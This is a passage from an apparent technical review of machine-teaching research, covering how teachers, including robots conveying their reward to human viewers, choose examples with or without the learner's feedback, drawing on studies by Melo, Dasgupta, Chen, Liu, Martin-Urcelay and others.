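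Errors in the student's answers also matter, because the convergence proof assumes that they shrink toward zero as the lesson goes on. If they don't, the teacher treats each answer as exact and passes its error on to the student. If the precisions are both 1 and the answers are typically off by 0.5, the student's error settles near 0.5. After more than eight examples, that is larger than the error left by a teacher who misjudged the prior by 4 and never asked. In a simulation by Melo and colleagues, where the answers did become more accurate, the teacher who asked needed 4 examples to reach the error that the teacher who didn't ask reached after 20.

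### Sixty-two students guess the rent

Melo and colleagues also tested the method on people. They asked 62 engineering students to estimate the average monthly rent of a one-bedroom apartment in an unnamed American city. In each round, the student guessed the average and then saw an example, supposedly a real rent from that city. The rounds continued until the guess was within \$50 of the target, up to a maximum of 30. Each student did this for three cities, with averages of \$500, \$1,000 and \$1,500.

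One group saw rents that the teacher computed from each student's latest guess. Another saw random rents around the true average, with a standard deviation of \$300. For the third group, the teacher used the first three guesses to estimate the student's prior and ignored the rest. Since everyone guessed in every round, guessing can't explain the differences between the groups.

The students whose answers guided the teaching had the smallest errors:

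| Comparison with the group that got feedback-based rents | Round 8 | Round 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Random rents | p = 0.00004 | p = 0.015 |
| Rents based on an estimated prior | p = 0.03 | p = 0.006 |

Multiplying each value by four, a rough correction for four comparisons, leaves only the top-left and bottom-right values below 0.05. Students in every group could learn the averages within 30 rounds, so feedback mainly made them faster. Melo and colleagues also conclude that teaching from a wrong model may be no better than using random examples. The two groups without feedback did end up close together, but the paper reports no test of that difference.

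This task differs greatly from inferring a robot's reward. The students were learning one number and could state their belief in dollars, so each answer showed how wrong they were and in which direction. A passenger can't report a belief about five reward weights that way. In the study of closed-loop teaching by Lee and colleagues, many people couldn't give the right sign for every weight. The teacher could also invent rents, whereas a robot that shows its real behavior can't invent its examples.

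### Teaching someone whose way of reasoning is unknown

Melo and colleagues assume the teacher knows that the student is estimating an average. *Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption. Its learner has a collection of possible rules that label each item yes or no. The teacher knows only that the correct rule is in the collection and that the learner always holds a rule that fits every example so far.

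Without feedback, such a teacher may have to show everything. One of the paper's constructions works like this for a car. Each situation has three features, and the car brakes when they are positive:

| Situation | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The car doesn't brake in the three mirror-image situations, which have the same numbers with minus signs. Each viewer attends to one feature and looks for the cutoff. A viewer who attends to feature 1 needs only A and its mirror image, the two situations where that feature is closest to zero. But if the robot leaves out A, this viewer sees braking only at values of 2 or more, and may put the cutoff at 1.5 and wrongly predict that the car won't brake in A. The same goes for B with feature 2 and C with feature 3. A robot that doesn't know which feature its viewer attends to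 must therefore show all six situations. With 10,000 features, it must show 20,000 situations, although any one viewer needs only two.

Dasgupta and colleagues conclude from constructions like this that, in the worst case, a teacher without feedback can do no better than random examples. But if the robot has a list of $k$ possible viewers, each of whom needs $t$ examples, it can show every viewer's set using at most $kt$ examples. Hedging this way is still practical when the list is short and includes the real viewer.

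With feedback, the teacher doesn't need a list. The method gives each of the $m$ situations a weight of $1/m$ and a random threshold, and then repeats these steps:

1. Ask the learner to predict every situation, and stop if all the predictions are right.
2. Double the weights of the situations the learner got wrong until those weights add up to at least one.
3. Show the situations whose weights have just passed their thresholds.

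If the ideal set for this learner has $t$ examples and the learner has $N$ possible rules, then the expected number of examples is at most

$$\big(1 + t\log_2(2m)\big)\Big(\ln N + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the method takes more than $t\log_2(2m)$ rounds. In the case with 10,000 features, each feature takes at most six different values, so a viewer who attends to one of them has at most seven possible rules. If the teacher knows this and sets $\delta$ to 0.1, the bound is about 134 examples instead of 20,000.

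The proof uses the unknown ideal set of $t$ situations. Every wrong rule gets at least one of them wrong, since otherwise the set wouldn't rule it out. Each doubling step therefore doubles the weight of at least one of these $t$ situations. A weight starts at $1/m$ and never exceeds 2, so it can double at most $\log_2(2m)$ times, which allows at most $t\log_2(2m)$ doubling steps. Each step adds at most one to the combined weight of all situations. The combined weight limits the number of examples, because a situation's chance of passing its threshold is at most proportional to its weight. The thresholds are low enough that once the situations a wrong rule gets wrong reach a combined weight of one, the teacher has almost certainly shown an example that contradicts the rule.

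### Why the theorem helps machines more than people

The bound doesn't count the questions the teacher asks. In the driving simulator, which has 21,216 situations, if ten examples would be enough for a viewer with 1,000 candidate rewards, the bound is about 1,425 examples, but the method might ask more than three million questions. Dasgupta and colleagues say that the method suits machines better than people. They also prove that no method can avoid the problem completely, because a learner might be wrong about a single situation, and a teacher who knows nothing about the learner can discover this only by asking about that situation or showing it.

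People also don't fit the assumptions well. They forget examples and give answers that contradict them. A passenger who never notices the distance between cars can't hold the correct rule. *Teaching with Limited Information on the Learner's Behaviour* (Cicalese, Filho and colleagues, 2020) addresses this last problem by letting the teacher aim for the best approximation that the learner can hold. The paper also proves better bounds for two learners that are easier to teach, one that moves to a rule close to its current one and one that picks at random among the rules that fit the examples. The original learner may always switch to whichever fitting rule is least convenient for the teacher, and a real passenger is probably more like either of the other two.

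When the learner is a machine, the method can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Dasgupta and colleagues used it to cut 4,000 artificial data points to 19 that taught a standard classifier the same thing. Out of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, they needed 4,445 to come within one percentage point of the accuracy reached by training on all of them.

Fewer examples don't necessarily mean less time, though. *Time-Constrained Learning* (Filho, Laber and colleagues, 2022) compared teachers that had to train a model within a fixed time, using five types of model and 20 datasets. The black-box method did worse than a teacher that kept doubling the number of random examples. It spends much of its time checking the model's predictions and adds only a few examples per round. The paper's own method did better than both. It also grows the training set quickly, but draws about a fifth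 of the new examples from cases the model gets wrong and the rest at random. Feedback takes patience from people rather than computing time, so the exact results don't transfer to them, but for both people and machines, counting only the examples underestimates the burden of feedback.

### When the teacher already knows how the learner reasons

*Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (Chen, Singla and colleagues, 2018) examines three learner models and finds that feedback does not reduce the number of examples needed in two of them. Each learner keeps track of the rules that fit all the examples so far and holds one of them as its current guess. The teacher knows the learner's first guess and how it chooses the next one. An adaptive teacher also sees every later guess, while a non-adaptive teacher plans all the examples in advance.

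In the simplest model, the learner may pick any rule that fits the examples. In another, it ranks all rules in a fixed order, such as simplest first, and picks the highest-ranked one that fits. Either way, the teacher can be sure of success only after ruling out every wrong rule the learner might pick. Those rules are the same whatever the learner currently guesses, so seeing the guess doesn't reduce the number of examples needed in the worst case and can only reveal that the learner happened to reach the right rule early.

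The remaining learner prefers rules close to its current guess, so a teacher who can see that guess can steer the learner in small steps. Chen and colleagues note that feedback can help only if the learner also has ties, or several rules it likes equally. Without ties, a teacher who knows the starting guess can predict every later one.

The main example uses a grid on which the target is one rectangle and the learner starts with two. The learner prefers small edits and is reluctant to delete a rectangle. In the worst case, a non-adaptive teacher has to work through the wrong cells inside the learner's starting rectangles, while an adaptive teacher can watch how the learner shrinks them and use that to choose the next cell. If the starting guess covers $s$ cells, the non-adaptive teacher needs more examples than the adaptive one by a factor that grows at least as fast as $s/\log s$.

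People seem to prefer small edits. Chen and colleagues had 215 online participants draw rectangles that fitted some colored cells, then revise them when the cells changed. In sessions where one rectangle would also have fitted the new cells, participants who had drawn two still used two 89% of the time. But participants could drag the edges of their old rectangles, which may have encouraged small changes.

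In a second study, 200 participants learned target rectangles from cells that the teacher revealed one at a time. The adaptive teacher needed significantly fewer cells than random selection or a greedy teacher that ruled out as many rules as possible with each cell. Most of the advantage over the greedy teacher came when people had to go from two rectangles to one. But the greedy teacher also didn't model learners' preference for small edits, and the study left out the non-adaptive teacher that did. So the result supports combining feedback with a better model of the learner, but can't show how much each contributed.

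The theorems of Chen and Dasgupta are compatible because Chen's teacher knows the learner's rules and preferences in advance, while Dasgupta's must find the learner's mistakes by asking questions. The same distinction applies to a robot's viewers. If the robot knows an elimination observer's tolerance, features and distance measure, it can calculate exactly which rewards the viewer has ruled out. It can also calculate the beliefs of a soft observer who follows Bayes' rule with known settings. Questions become useful when those settings are unknown, or when the viewer slips, forgets or jumps to conclusions in ways the robot can't predict. All of these are likely with people, which is a reason to expect feedback to help somewhat, even though the standard observer models predict no benefit.

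### Testing first or testing during the lesson

A teacher can collect all of the learner's feedback before the lesson. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2018) does this with a learner that adjusts $d$ weights after every example. The teacher knows how the learner updates its weights but not their current values, and the two may describe the same example with different features.

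The teacher starts by giving the learner an exam. If the learner answers each question with the exact weighted sum of its features, each answer gives a linear equation in the learner's weights, and $d$ well-chosen questions reveal all $d$ weights. When the teacher's and learner's features differ only by a rotation or reflection, one exam is enough because the teacher can calculate every later change in the weights. Otherwise, the teacher has to repeat the exam before each example.

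Yes-or-no answers contain much less information than exact sums. With them, the number of questions grows with the square of $d$, and the teacher can only estimate the weights and has to know their overall size. A passenger who picks one of a few possible paths gives answers closer to yes-or-no answers than to exact sums.

The results of an early exam can also go out of date. Liu and colleagues consider a learner whose forgetting makes its weights drift at random. They show that a teacher that knows only the starting weights can no longer make the learner converge quickly, but one that keeps testing the learner can. In their simulations, teachers that used exams came close to one that could see the learner's weights. But for yes-or-no answers, the graphs leave out the rounds spent on exams, so they show how many examples the learner needed but not how long the whole lesson took.

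Martin-Urcelay, Rozell and Bloch, in *Online Machine Teaching under Learner Uncertainty*, teach and estimate at the same time. Their learner has weights $w$ and a known learning rate $\eta$. After an example $x$ with label $y$, it updates to

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,(w^\top x - y)\,x$$

The teacher keeps a best estimate $\hat w$ of these weights and a matrix $C$ that describes its uncertainty about them. To move the learner toward the target $\theta^*$, it picks the example that maximizes the expected drop in squared error:

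$$\underbrace{(2-\eta\lVert x\rVert^2)\,x^\top C x}_{\text{exploration}} + \underbrace{2\,(y-\hat w^\top x)\,(\theta^*-\hat w)^\top x}_{\text{exploitation}} - \underbrace{\eta\lVert x\rVert^2\,(y-\hat w^\top x)^2}_{\text{regularization}}$$

The exploration term favors examples in directions where the teacher is unsure of the learner's weights. The exploitation term favors examples that move the estimated learner toward the target, and the regularization term penalizes examples that would make it overshoot.

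Exploration is useful even if the learner never answers. Suppose a learner has one weight, a learning rate of 0.5 and examples with $x = 1$. Each example moves the weight halfway to $y$, so two learners who start 4 apart are 2 apart after one example and less than 0.01 apart after nine. The teacher becomes more certain of the learner's weight because the starting point matters less after each example. Melo and colleagues' student would still be 0.4 off after nine examples, because a student who averages all the data gives each new example less influence than the one before. How long a wrong prior matters therefore depends on whether people average all the examples or mostly follow recent ones.

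Martin-Urcelay and colleagues state that the learner's error falls exponentially even without feedback, as it does when the teacher can see the learner's weights. The proof appears to have a gap, because it compares the teacher's choice with an example aimed at the learner's exact error, which the teacher doesn't know. If the teacher is equally unsure of two weights and its best estimate of them already matches the target, a single example can remove at most half of the expected squared error, while a teacher who knew the error could remove all of it. Exponential improvement is still plausible, since the teacher can correct one direction after another, but it may be much slower when there are many weights.

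With feedback, the learner returns a noisy version of its weighted sum for each example it sees. The teacher combines this with its own prediction using a Kalman filter, a standard method that gives noisy measurements less weight than precise ones. This avoids the weakness in Melo and colleagues' correction, which treats every answer as exact.

In a simulation with two-dimensional data, teaching and estimating together did better than testing first. After a short test, the teacher knew too little about the learner to choose good examples. A long test gave it accurate estimates, but the learner made no progress during it and never caught up. The comparison is somewhat unfair to testing first because it counts rounds, and a round of teaching and estimating together includes both an example and an answer. It also assumes that questions teach the learner nothing, although people can learn from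 them.

In another experiment, the teacher knew which Spanish words were positive or negative and taught this distinction to a learner that saw only Italian translations. Fifty words chosen by the teacher worked as well as 1,000 random ones, with or without feedback from the learner. But with feedback, the learner's accuracy dipped partway through, probably because the two languages don't match as neatly as the method assumes and the teacher became too sure of a wrong estimate. The dip was smaller when the teacher allowed for some unexplained change in the learner at each step. A robot that allows for viewers who change their style takes a similar precaution.

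Both papers require more knowledge of the learner than a robot usually has. They estimate what the learner currently believes, but take the formula for updating those beliefs as given. With people, the robot is least sure of how they update, and a test before the lesson can't reveal it. Two passengers with the same prior give the same answers at the start, even if one needs three examples to change their mind and the other needs eleven. In Liu and colleagues' method for finding an unknown learning rate, the teacher tests the learner, shows one example, and tests again. A robot therefore has to ask at least some of its questions after the first example.
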